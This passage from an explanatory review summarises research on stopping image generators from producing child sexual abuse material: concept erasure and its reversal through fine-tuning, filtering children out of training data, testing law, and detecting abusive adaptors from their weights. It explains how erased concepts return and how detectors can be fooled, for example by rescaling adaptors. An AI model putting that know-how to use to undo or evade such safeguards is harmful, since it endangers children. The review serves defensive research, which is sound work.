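Protecting the directions for pearls, eggs and table-tennis balls delayed the golf ball's return until checkpoint 4, while protecting those for tennis balls and footballs delayed it only until checkpoint 2. The delay depended on whether the protected concepts looked like a golf ball rather than whether they belonged to the same category.

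A more recent defence, SHACE, chooses where in the network to erase a concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning and tend to drift back towards their original behaviour in an erased model. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes the erasure elsewhere.

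They tested it on Van Gogh's style by fine-tuning erased models on pictures of a dog:

| Method | Asked by name, before | Asked by name, after | Searched-for input, before | Searched-for input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| UCE | 2% | 2% | 28% | 26% |
| SHACE | 0% | 4% | 10% | 20% |

SHACE has the lowest rates for inputs found by search, but those rates still doubled after fine-tuning. The published rates for this style differ in steps of two points, so a two-point difference may be a single picture. When the researchers erased guns instead, on direct requests protecting 30 random heads worked about as well as protecting the stable ones. The choice of heads mattered mainly for inputs found by search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method that edits a model's weights, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against someone deliberately training the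 erased concept back in.

Replacing a layer, as Kumar and colleagues do with BLOCK, stops users from leaving the erasure out. But it changes only what the rest of the model receives from the prompt, and the part that generates the image retains what it learned. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this makes the method a form of avoidance.

BLOCK has the advantage of being designed for current generators. Most of the evidence on whether erased concepts return comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out that newer models such as Flux have no separate cross-attention layers for methods like UCE to edit. Older methods applied to these models remove the target only partly, leaving what the paper calls "concept residue". UCE's good record under ordinary fine-tuning may therefore not extend to newer models.

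### Why two safeguards can be little better than one

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a generator to avoid a concept adds protection when the concept has already been erased. They took four versions of a model trained to avoid violent pictures, which differed in how far the training was allowed to change the original model, and added two methods that steer away from a list of unwanted words.

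| Erased model | Safe pictures, erasure alone | With first guidance method | With second guidance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most altered | 61% | 56% | 54% |
| Second | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Third | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Least altered | 19% | 58% | 57% |

Guidance helped a great deal with the version of the model that erasure had changed least. It added almost nothing to the second version and made the most altered one slightly worse.

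Shin and colleagues explain that this kind of guidance relies on the model's response to the unwanted words. As in negative prompting, the program subtracts what those words add to the model's prediction. An erased model has learned not to respond to the words, so there is little to subtract. Other wording that the guidance doesn't detect can still produce the violent content.

The researchers restored much of the benefit by replacing the words with a learned representation that the erased model still associates with violence. The share of safe pictures from the third version rose to 88% and 95%, but the pictures differed more from what the original model would have drawn. Finding the representation requires a collection of pictures of the unwanted content, which a developer can lawfully assemble for violence but not for CSAM.

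A filter on the finished picture doesn't depend on the model's response to words, so erasure wouldn't weaken it in this way.

### Who controls the model

If a company runs its own generator and doesn't let customers fine-tune it or alter the generation process, customers can only try to recover an erased concept through their inputs, which the company can filter and monitor. Erasure that steers the model away from the concept without removing it may then be a useful layer of protection.

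The company itself can still undo the erasure. Developers often improve an existing model by training it further, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a harmless update can restore what an earlier one removed. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the erasure again after each adaptation.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all three routes, and the developer can't recheck the copies. Someone who fine-tunes a supposedly safe model for a clothing catalogue may unknowingly remove its protection and then share the result. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the later user is responsible for the harm that follows. Current methods can't make an erasure irreversible, so the developer can't settle the question that way.

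### What this implies for "child"

None of the return rates above comes from erasing "child" or an age group. Mansi and colleagues mention a child drinking beer as a harmful combination of two harmless concepts, but this doesn't show that erasing "child" would last. The Princeton thesis tested "child" directly and found that older methods often fail even on ordinary prompts. That failure comes before the ones described here, in which a concept disappears and then returns.

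The rest is inference, but the mechanism gives some reason to expect the erasure of "child" to be less stable than the erasure of "golf ball". In the linear model, a concept returns to the extent that new training overlaps with it, and people often fine-tune generators on human faces. Other faces share far more with a child's face than a picture of a dog shares with a Van Gogh. Gao and colleagues would also expect the concepts a developer most wants to keep, such as young adults, to make relearning easier.

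With meta-unlearning, fine-tuning would damage those same concepts. If a photographer fine-tuned a model treated this way on family portraits, it could also stop drawing adults properly.

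## Removing images of children from the training data

Every erasure method starts with a model that has already learned what children look like. A developer could instead remove pictures of children from the training data, so that the model never learns the concept and there is nothing to recover. This works only if the developer finds nearly all of those pictures among millions or billions of others and the model cannot infer the concept from the remaining data. Large companies promised measures of this kind before anyone had tested whether they work.

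### What the companies promised

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Thorn and All Tech Is Human, 2024) asks developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. The two organizations expect this separation to make a model harder to misuse, both directly and after further training. A developer can also comply by removing the adult content and keeping the pictures of children.

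Ten companies signed the accompanying principles in April 2024, according to Thorn (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. The principles are vaguer than the recommendation, because signatories promise to address the risk of training on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, but not by any particular method. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate", whereas Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* explicitly commits the company to separating the two.

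A year later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected the companies' own accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not audit. Civitai and Invoke don't train models, and neither Anthropic nor Mistral AI offered an image generator it had built. Google and Meta described removing abuse material, and Mistral AI described removing all nudity. Only Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, described separating sexual content from depictions of children. It said its software was about 95% accurate for sexual content and generally less accurate for age estimation. Stability AI reported filtering adult content out of its data but did not mention removing images of children.

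Removing all adult content from the training data would be enough, but Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce sexually explicit pictures after its developers excluded the training images that a classifier scored as most explicit. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concluded that more companies need to address the combination of concepts. IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, is drafting a recommended practice on child safety for both open and closed models.

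### Finding the children in a dataset

Creţu and colleagues published the first test of child filtering in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. They began by comparing more than 20 ways to detect children automatically.

The study used two collections of captioned pictures from the web. CC3M has about 2.27 million pictures with tidied captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures that contain a face, with messier captions. People had labelled 10,000 CC3M pictures and 2,000 LAION-Face pictures by whether they showed a child, including drawings and partly visible bodies. The detectors could use the picture, the caption or both. The table gives the detector that found the most children with each of these three inputs.

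| Dataset | Evidence | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged | Flagged images that show a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

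The most sensitive detector combines a vision-language model, which processes both the image and its caption, with a long list of words that refer to children. The vision-language model alone found 89.8% of the child images in CC3M and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the others. Adding the word list caught another four in every hundred child images but nearly tripled the false alarms.

Specialised age estimators, which estimate age from a photographed face, did worse at finding children. On LAION-Face, the best version of one leading estimator found 76.4% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the other pictures. Another, MiVOLO, found 59.1%, and using the body as well as the face didn't help. The estimators probably classified many older children as adults and performed badly on drawings. A lack of faces can't explain most of the misses, since every picture in LAION-Face contains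 one. Creţu and colleagues also set the threshold at exactly 18, which left no margin for error.

Even these figures may be too favourable for people close to 18. The researchers left out 78 pictures on which the human labellers disagreed, and people near that age are likely to be overrepresented among them. Caetano and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 99.0% in *Neglected risks* (2025), but they tested only pictures whose captions contained words related to children, and they didn't count drawings.

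A detection rate of 93.9% still leaves many children in a large dataset. An estimated 41.9% of the pictures in CC3M contain people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the filter misses 6.1% of the children:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

The filter removed 27.2% of the dataset, about 617,000 pictures. Only about 151,000 of these would have shown children, so roughly three quarters were probably removed by mistake.

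The most sensitive detector would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process LAION-Face, so the researchers used the CC3M filter there too. It detected only 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000 in the dataset. Commercial generators train on far larger collections. If 7% of two billion pictures showed children, the same share as in CC3M, a filter that missed 6.1% of those pictures would leave about 8.5 million.

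### Counting attempts

To test whether the leftover pictures matter, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. They trained only the denoiser, as developers usually do. They started the models for filtered and unfiltered data from the same weights and kept the training pictures in the same order, so differences between the models should come from the filtering.

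The researchers could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they used a proxy concept, a child wearing glasses. The glasses stand in for nudity, the second component of the illegal combination. Both can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child, but glasses raise no ethical problem.

More than a thousand people rated the pictures, each seeing 12 from a single experiment. An attempt counted as successful if a rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. If r is the share of successful attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The measure of difficulty is the smallest n for which:

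1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

If half of all attempts succeed, the difficulty is 5, because four attempts give a 94% chance, just below the target, and five give 97%. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the difficulty is 29.

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts on CC3M and 9 on LAION-Face, only a few more than the unfiltered ones. These limits imply that roughly 22% to 24% of attempts succeeded on CC3M and 28% to 31% on LAION-Face. Raters' confidence in what they saw fell by 2.4 and 2.1 points, respectively, on a seven-point scale, so filtering clearly affected the pictures even though it was only a small obstacle.

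Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose how long success should take, such as 20 years, and check whether a model meets that standard. If each attempt took ten seconds, 20 years would allow about 63 million of them, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million.

### Older faces from the same request

The clearest effect of filtering was on age. Among the pictures that raters thought showed a child wearing glasses, the average perceived age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years on CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 on LAION-Face. After adjustment for style and picture quality, the increases were 7.9 and 7.3 years. These averages exclude pictures of obvious adults, so the shift across all pictures generated for these requests was probably larger.

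Given the same request and the same starting noise, the filtered and unfiltered models often produced pictures with much the same clothes, background, and head and hand positions, but the person was older in the filtered model's version. This difference resembles the effect of an age slider, although no slider was used.

The text encoder helps explain the result. Its training data had not been filtered, so its output still specified someone very young. The denoiser had been trained on few images of children, so it drew the youngest-looking people it could. The request still led to the young end of a continuous age range, but filtering had made that end older. If the model had stored "child" separately from other ages, we might expect it to draw either a normal child or something unrelated. Lu and colleagues' account of removal similarly predicts that a model that can no longer draw a French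 horn will draw its nearest relative.

The leftover pictures may also have caused the shift. A filter probably misses more teenagers than toddlers, because teenagers are harder to tell from adults. The denoiser may then have learned what a child looks like from a small set of pictures of mostly older children. The study doesn't report the ages of the children the filter missed, so it can't separate this explanation from the first.

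If the model mainly copies the images of children that the filter missed, a better filter should push the apparent age up further, perhaps past 18. If it extrapolates from young adults to younger faces, even a perfect filter might leave a model that can draw people who look 16 or 17. The researchers compared pictures, not activations, so their evidence about how the model represents age is indirect. Either way, nothing in the results suggests that the model has a boundary at 18. A picture of someone who looks 15 still shows a minor, so the shift in apparent age doesn't solve the legal problem.

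Further training undid most of the protection and could also introduce a concept absent from a model's original training data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out images of children give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's recommendation, however, applies to open models.

### Mothers, women and playgrounds

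Removing pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. To measure this effect, Creţu and colleagues used each model to generate 50 pictures of a mother, 50 of a woman and 50 of a playground.

| Request | Models trained on CC3M | Models trained on LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | Easier to generate; looked 12.5 years older | No clear change in difficulty; looked 8.8 years older and more often appeared as artwork or a doll |
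| Woman | No clear change | No clear change in difficulty or age; more often appeared as artwork or a doll |
| Playground | No clear change | Much harder to generate |

The difference in playgrounds probably comes from the datasets. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so the filter would have kept many pictures of empty playgrounds. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in playground pictures are children's.

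Mothers may have become easier to draw on CC3M because the remaining pictures contained fewer children and were simpler to learn from. The mothers looked older because the filter removed pictures of some kinds of mother more often than others. Suppose a dataset has 60 pictures of mothers with young children and 40 pictures of other mothers. The mothers average 32 years old in the first group and 50 in the second, so the overall average is 39. If a filter removes 54 pictures from the first group and none from the second, the average rises to almost 48, even though nobody meant to change how the model draws adults.

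A larger dataset wouldn't correct this, because the proportions would stay the same, but it would probably help with playgrounds, since more pictures of them would remain. The usual measure of overall picture quality changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss these effects.

More precise filtering also failed to solve the problem. For each dataset, the researchers trained another model using a filter that wrongly removed far fewer images but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer appeared more often as artwork. But on CC3M, mothers still looked older and playgrounds were harder to generate than without filtering, so some of the damage comes from removing the images of children themselves.

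### Small models and a stand-in

The tested models are much smaller than commercial ones and use the old Stable Diffusion 1 design. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to offer even less protection in larger models. At a fixed detection rate, a filter misses more images of children in a larger training set, and larger models are also better at combining concepts. The fall from 12 attempts on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face is consistent with this, but the filter also caught a smaller share of the images of children in LAION-Face, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

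A large company might be able to afford human reviewers and miss fewer images of children, but nobody knows how few would be few enough. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, list the effect of partial data cleaning among the field's open problems and call for studies with proxy datasets. They cite evidence that a model needs some minimum number of examples before it can combine a concept with others. If that minimum were 1,000 pictures, a filter applied to a collection with 140 million pictures of children would have to miss fewer than one in 140,000 of them.

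However, not all the leftover pictures are equally useful to a model. It may learn very little from one with a child in the distant background. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures matter and focusing on detecting those, which could be easier than finding every child.

The proxy could make filtering look weaker or stronger than it is. Glasses are common and the researchers left them in the data, so some of the pictures of children that remained after filtering probably showed them wearing glasses. The model may not have had to combine two concepts it had learned separately. A developer who also removes adult content would make the illegal combination harder to generate, and this experiment doesn't measure that effect. On the other hand, the test covers only pictures with faces, and the researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses. They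 can't lawfully check how well the proxy predicts the real risk.

### Filtering as one layer

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a company that runs its own generator would normally combine it with other safeguards, such as blocking requests, screening finished pictures and closing accounts. Stability AI described several such measures for its online service. A modest reduction in the model's success rate is more useful alongside these safeguards, because each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice the misuse.

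Combining layers works best when they fail in different cases. Filtering the training data would make generated pictures of children rarer, but the children in those that remain would look older, so an age estimator that screens finished pictures could miss a larger share of them. Suppose the estimator blocks pictures of anyone it judges to be under 18, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years. It would pass only about one in 8,000 pictures of people who look 7, but 16% of pictures of people who look 15. Raising the threshold to 21 would cut the 16% to about 2%, but it would also block more pictures of young adults.

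## Checking modified image models without generating images

Researchers can check whether a model still draws French horns by generating pictures and counting the horns. In the United States and many other countries, they can't lawfully do this for CSAM, so they can't use this method to test for the outputs that matter most.

The gap is especially serious for adaptors, which users upload to hosting platforms for others to download. A platform has to decide whether to distribute each file, and the uploader's description is a poor guide. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 image adaptors on one large platform and found detailed training records in only about a fifth of them.

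### What the law allows

According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States whatever the purpose, even if the attempt fails. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers legally obscene computer-generated images even if they show no real child, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a summary by the law firm Traverse Legal.

Some researchers and companies want an exception for safety tests. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal from Stanford for a safe harbor, which would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to clarify when an attempt is a crime and to protect good-faith prevention work. These are only proposals, so they don't protect testers.

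Releasing an untested model may also be legally risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for providing a generative model.

Britain has gone further towards permitting tests. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for people it authorises to test whether a technology can produce illegal material. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

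Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence by regulations. They don't appear to have made any as of late 2026, so a British developer who generated illegal images as a test would still have no defence under this section.

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model or other tool made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. In May 2026, the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet stated that such models were not yet illegal in the UK. In August, the official text of the Act still listed the offence as prospective, with no start date.

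Once the offence applies, an online service that stores a user's file will be protected if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. The Act doesn't specify whether a warning from an automated classifier counts as knowledge, which could matter a lot to a platform that screens every upload.

American and British law also differ on the images themselves. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts a US ruling with British law. A company that works in both countries has to obey both sets of laws, and a British authorisation would be no defence to an American charge.

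### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed Gaussian probing with Thorn to check adaptors without producing pictures. Their program loads an adaptor into the image generator it was made for, feeds in random noise without a prompt, and runs the denoiser. At each denoising step, it records the activations at chosen layers, including the denoiser's middle layer in the Stable Diffusion models. It then averages the recordings:

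Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is one of m random noise samples, T is the number of denoising steps, and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the activation at step t. The inner sum averages over the steps and the outer sum averages over the noise samples.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the program uses two noise samples and two steps. One sample gives activations of (1, 4) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 3). The other gives (2, 5) and (4, 3), which average to (3, 4). The adaptor's overall average is (2.5, 3.5), and a linear classifier uses these two numbers to assign the adaptor to a category. The real tests used 30 steps and up to 1,024 noise samples.

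The method relies on an adaptor changing the model's activations even when nobody asks for its subject. For a small change to the weights, the effect is approximately:

H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J · Δ

H(0) is the activation without the adaptor, and J is the activation's sensitivity to each weight. Weight changes that hardly affect the model's computation therefore barely alter the formula's result, whereas a classifier that uses the raw weights receives all of these changes as input. The formula doesn't guarantee that harmful and harmless adaptors shift the activations differently, so the researchers had to test this.

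The program never passes the result to the autoencoder, so it never produces a visible picture. But it does run the denoiser, so partly denoised latent images exist in memory. The researchers also chose not to improve the classifier's accuracy by optimising the noise. They warn that optimised noise might lead the model towards illegal images, and that searching for it could count as intent to generate them.

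### Tests on lawful content

The researchers measured performance mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful adaptor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every harmful adaptor scores higher than every harmless one.

If two harmful adaptors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless adaptor. The harmful adaptor has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common harmful adaptors are, but a platform needs to know both to predict how many of its warnings will be correct.

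For the controlled tests, the researchers trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, after screening the data for CSAM. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't use them as a shortcut. The tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters.

Gaussian probing and a classifier based on raw weights both separated the two groups almost perfectly. On adaptors from datasets left out of training, the raw-weight classifier did better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, while Gaussian probing did better for SDXL.

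A further check showed that raw weights had an unfair advantage because they also distinguished adaptors trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures. Their results therefore reflected the dataset as well as the type of content. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing did little better than chance at distinguishing the two ordinary collections but still separated ordinary from adult content. On SDXL, its results reflected both dataset and content type. Scripted conversations had a similar problem, since a word counter could identify the user's age group as accurately as a probe could.

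The researchers found another shortcut in about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from a public platform. Adaptors for adult content tended to make larger changes to the model, and a classifier given only the size of the changes did about as well as one given the raw weights. Size is easy to alter, so they trained both methods on the original adaptors and tested them on copies whose changes had been made the same size.

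| Method | AUROC, original adaptors | AUROC, rescaled adaptors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

Gaussian probing did not depend on the size of the changes. But rescaling is only one possible manipulation, and the researchers call for more work on others.

### The test on illegal adaptors

The researchers then tested the method on adaptors specialised for CSAM. Authorised bodies kept these files throughout, and the researchers never held them or any illegal images. The classifier had to distinguish between adaptors for ordinary content, lawful adult content and CSAM.

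Gaussian probing identified every illegal adaptor. The last column of the table is calculated from the sample sizes. It gives the highest miss rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no misses among n adaptors, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Model | Illegal adaptors | Missed | Noise samples per adaptor | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 512 | 15% |
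| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 512 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

Even these limits assume that the adaptors are a random sample of those in circulation. Authorised bodies can only supply files that someone has already found, and several may come from the same source, so new adaptors could be harder to detect. The researchers also used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the files and tests on the remaining fifth in each round, so each round for Stable Diffusion 1.5 tested only three or four illegal adaptors.

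False alarms were most common on FLUX, where the classifier labelled 4.21% of the ordinary adaptors and 1.90% of the adult ones as CSAM. On the other two models, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary adaptors. Some of the flagged adult adaptors may have been trained partly on illegal material, so the researchers recommend inspecting them before counting them as errors.

Zewe's MIT news article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports that the method identified adaptors specialised for CSAM with "100 percent accuracy". That figure is the method's recall, the share of illegal adaptors it caught, and doesn't account for false alarms. The paper more cautiously presents the results as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, and does not claim near-perfect detection on a real platform.

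As with detecting minors among mostly adult users, false alarms matter more when the target is rare. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were illegal and a classifier flagged all of them along with 4% of the rest, only about one flagged upload in 41 would be illegal. Staff couldn't lawfully settle doubtful cases by generating pictures, so they would need other evidence or help from an authorised body.

The test also covers only adaptors trained directly on illegal material. Users can load several adaptors together or merge them into a model, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave these cases out. A platform that checks each file separately could miss a capability that arises only from a combination.

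### Does the classifier detect age?

In this test, the illegal adaptors differed from the ordinary ones in both sexual content and depicted age. They differed from the lawful adult ones in depicted age, and perhaps also in source or training method. A perfect result therefore doesn't show which of these differences the classifier used.

Suppose the activations provide two scores, one for sexual content and one for youth. Ordinary adaptors score (0, 0), lawful adult ones score (1, 0), and illegal ones score (1, 1). A rule that flags any youth score above 0.5 identifies all the illegal adaptors and no others. So does a rule that adds the two scores and flags any total above 1.5.

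An adaptor for illustrating children's books would score (0, 1), so the youth rule would flag it but the combined rule wouldn't. The published test has no separate group of such adaptors, so we can't tell from it which rule the classifier resembles. The higher rate of false alarms among ordinary FLUX adaptors would be evidence for the youth rule if many of them depicted children, but the paper doesn't report what they depicted.

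Researchers could lawfully add the missing group, since it needs only ordinary pictures. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have already trained 300 adaptors of this kind on AI-generated faces in three groups (child, youth and adult). They took all the faces from one dataset and randomly varied the training settings.

Their own detector reads the adaptor's weights and never runs the image generator. In the simplest case, an adaptor changes a table of weights by:

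ΔW = γ w aᵀ

Here a is the cue that activates the change, w is what the change adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. The detector extracts the direction of w using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. With w = (0.6, 0.8), a = (1, 0) and γ = 5, the change adds (3, 4) to the output when the cue is present. Doubling γ gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction, so rescaling an adaptor doesn't affect the detector.

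When the adaptors differed only in apparent age, this method had an average AUROC of 0.993, and Gaussian probing had 0.967. Gaussian probing can therefore detect depicted age without relying on sexual content. Age plausibly contributed to the result on illegal adaptors, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

The weight-based detector also worked sensibly outside its training data. When Africa and colleagues applied it to 627 adaptors for subjects such as birds, textures and landscapes, it never assigned one to an age group with more than 70% confidence. On adaptors trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, its estimate rose steadily with the share of child faces (rank correlation 0.94).

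The results were weaker near the boundary between child and adult. In a harder test, the researchers concealed what the adaptors had learned about age. The AUROC was still 0.96 for the child group but only 0.68 for the youth group. The youth group is also too broad to show whether the detector could distinguish 17 from 19.

### What proxy concepts can replace

All the open experiments on this problem use proxy concepts, and each proxy reproduces only part of the illegal category.

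| Proxy | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptors for adult pornography | Sexual content | Depicted age under 18 |
| Adaptors for faces of different ages | Depicted age | Sexual content |
| A child wearing glasses, used by Creţu and colleagues | A child combined with a second concept | Sexual content |

Proxies let researchers train detectors, compare methods and publish data that others can check, without exposing anyone to abusive images. They also help researchers find shortcuts, such as the size of an adaptor's changes. For age, labelled proxies seem to be necessary. When Africa and colleagues looked only for adaptors that seemed unusual, they could pick out textures and scenes but did no better than chance on age.

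Tests on a proxy can't establish the error rate for the illegal category or the right threshold for detecting it. Africa and colleagues state that their results don't guarantee the detector would work on adaptors that combine children and sexual content. Detecting each component separately is weak evidence that the detector would recognize the combination, because the two signals may interfere with each other inside the model.

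Proxy scores can rank the wrong method higher. On lawful content from unfamiliar datasets, raw weights beat Gaussian probing on two of the three models. On the illegal adaptors, raw weights did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. The researchers attribute this to the large number of weights and the small number of illegal examples. Their lawful tests didn't reproduce that scarcity, because they had 1,000 adaptors in each group. Future proxy tests could reproduce it by training on only 18 or 34 examples.

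Some tests will still have to use real illegal adaptors, and few people can run them. Kale and colleagues point out that there are no standard evaluation datasets because the law restricts access to the material. Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld the details of their illegal adaptors to prevent misuse, so outside researchers can't repeat the most important part of the study. An authorised body could test competing detectors on the same files and publish only the scores.
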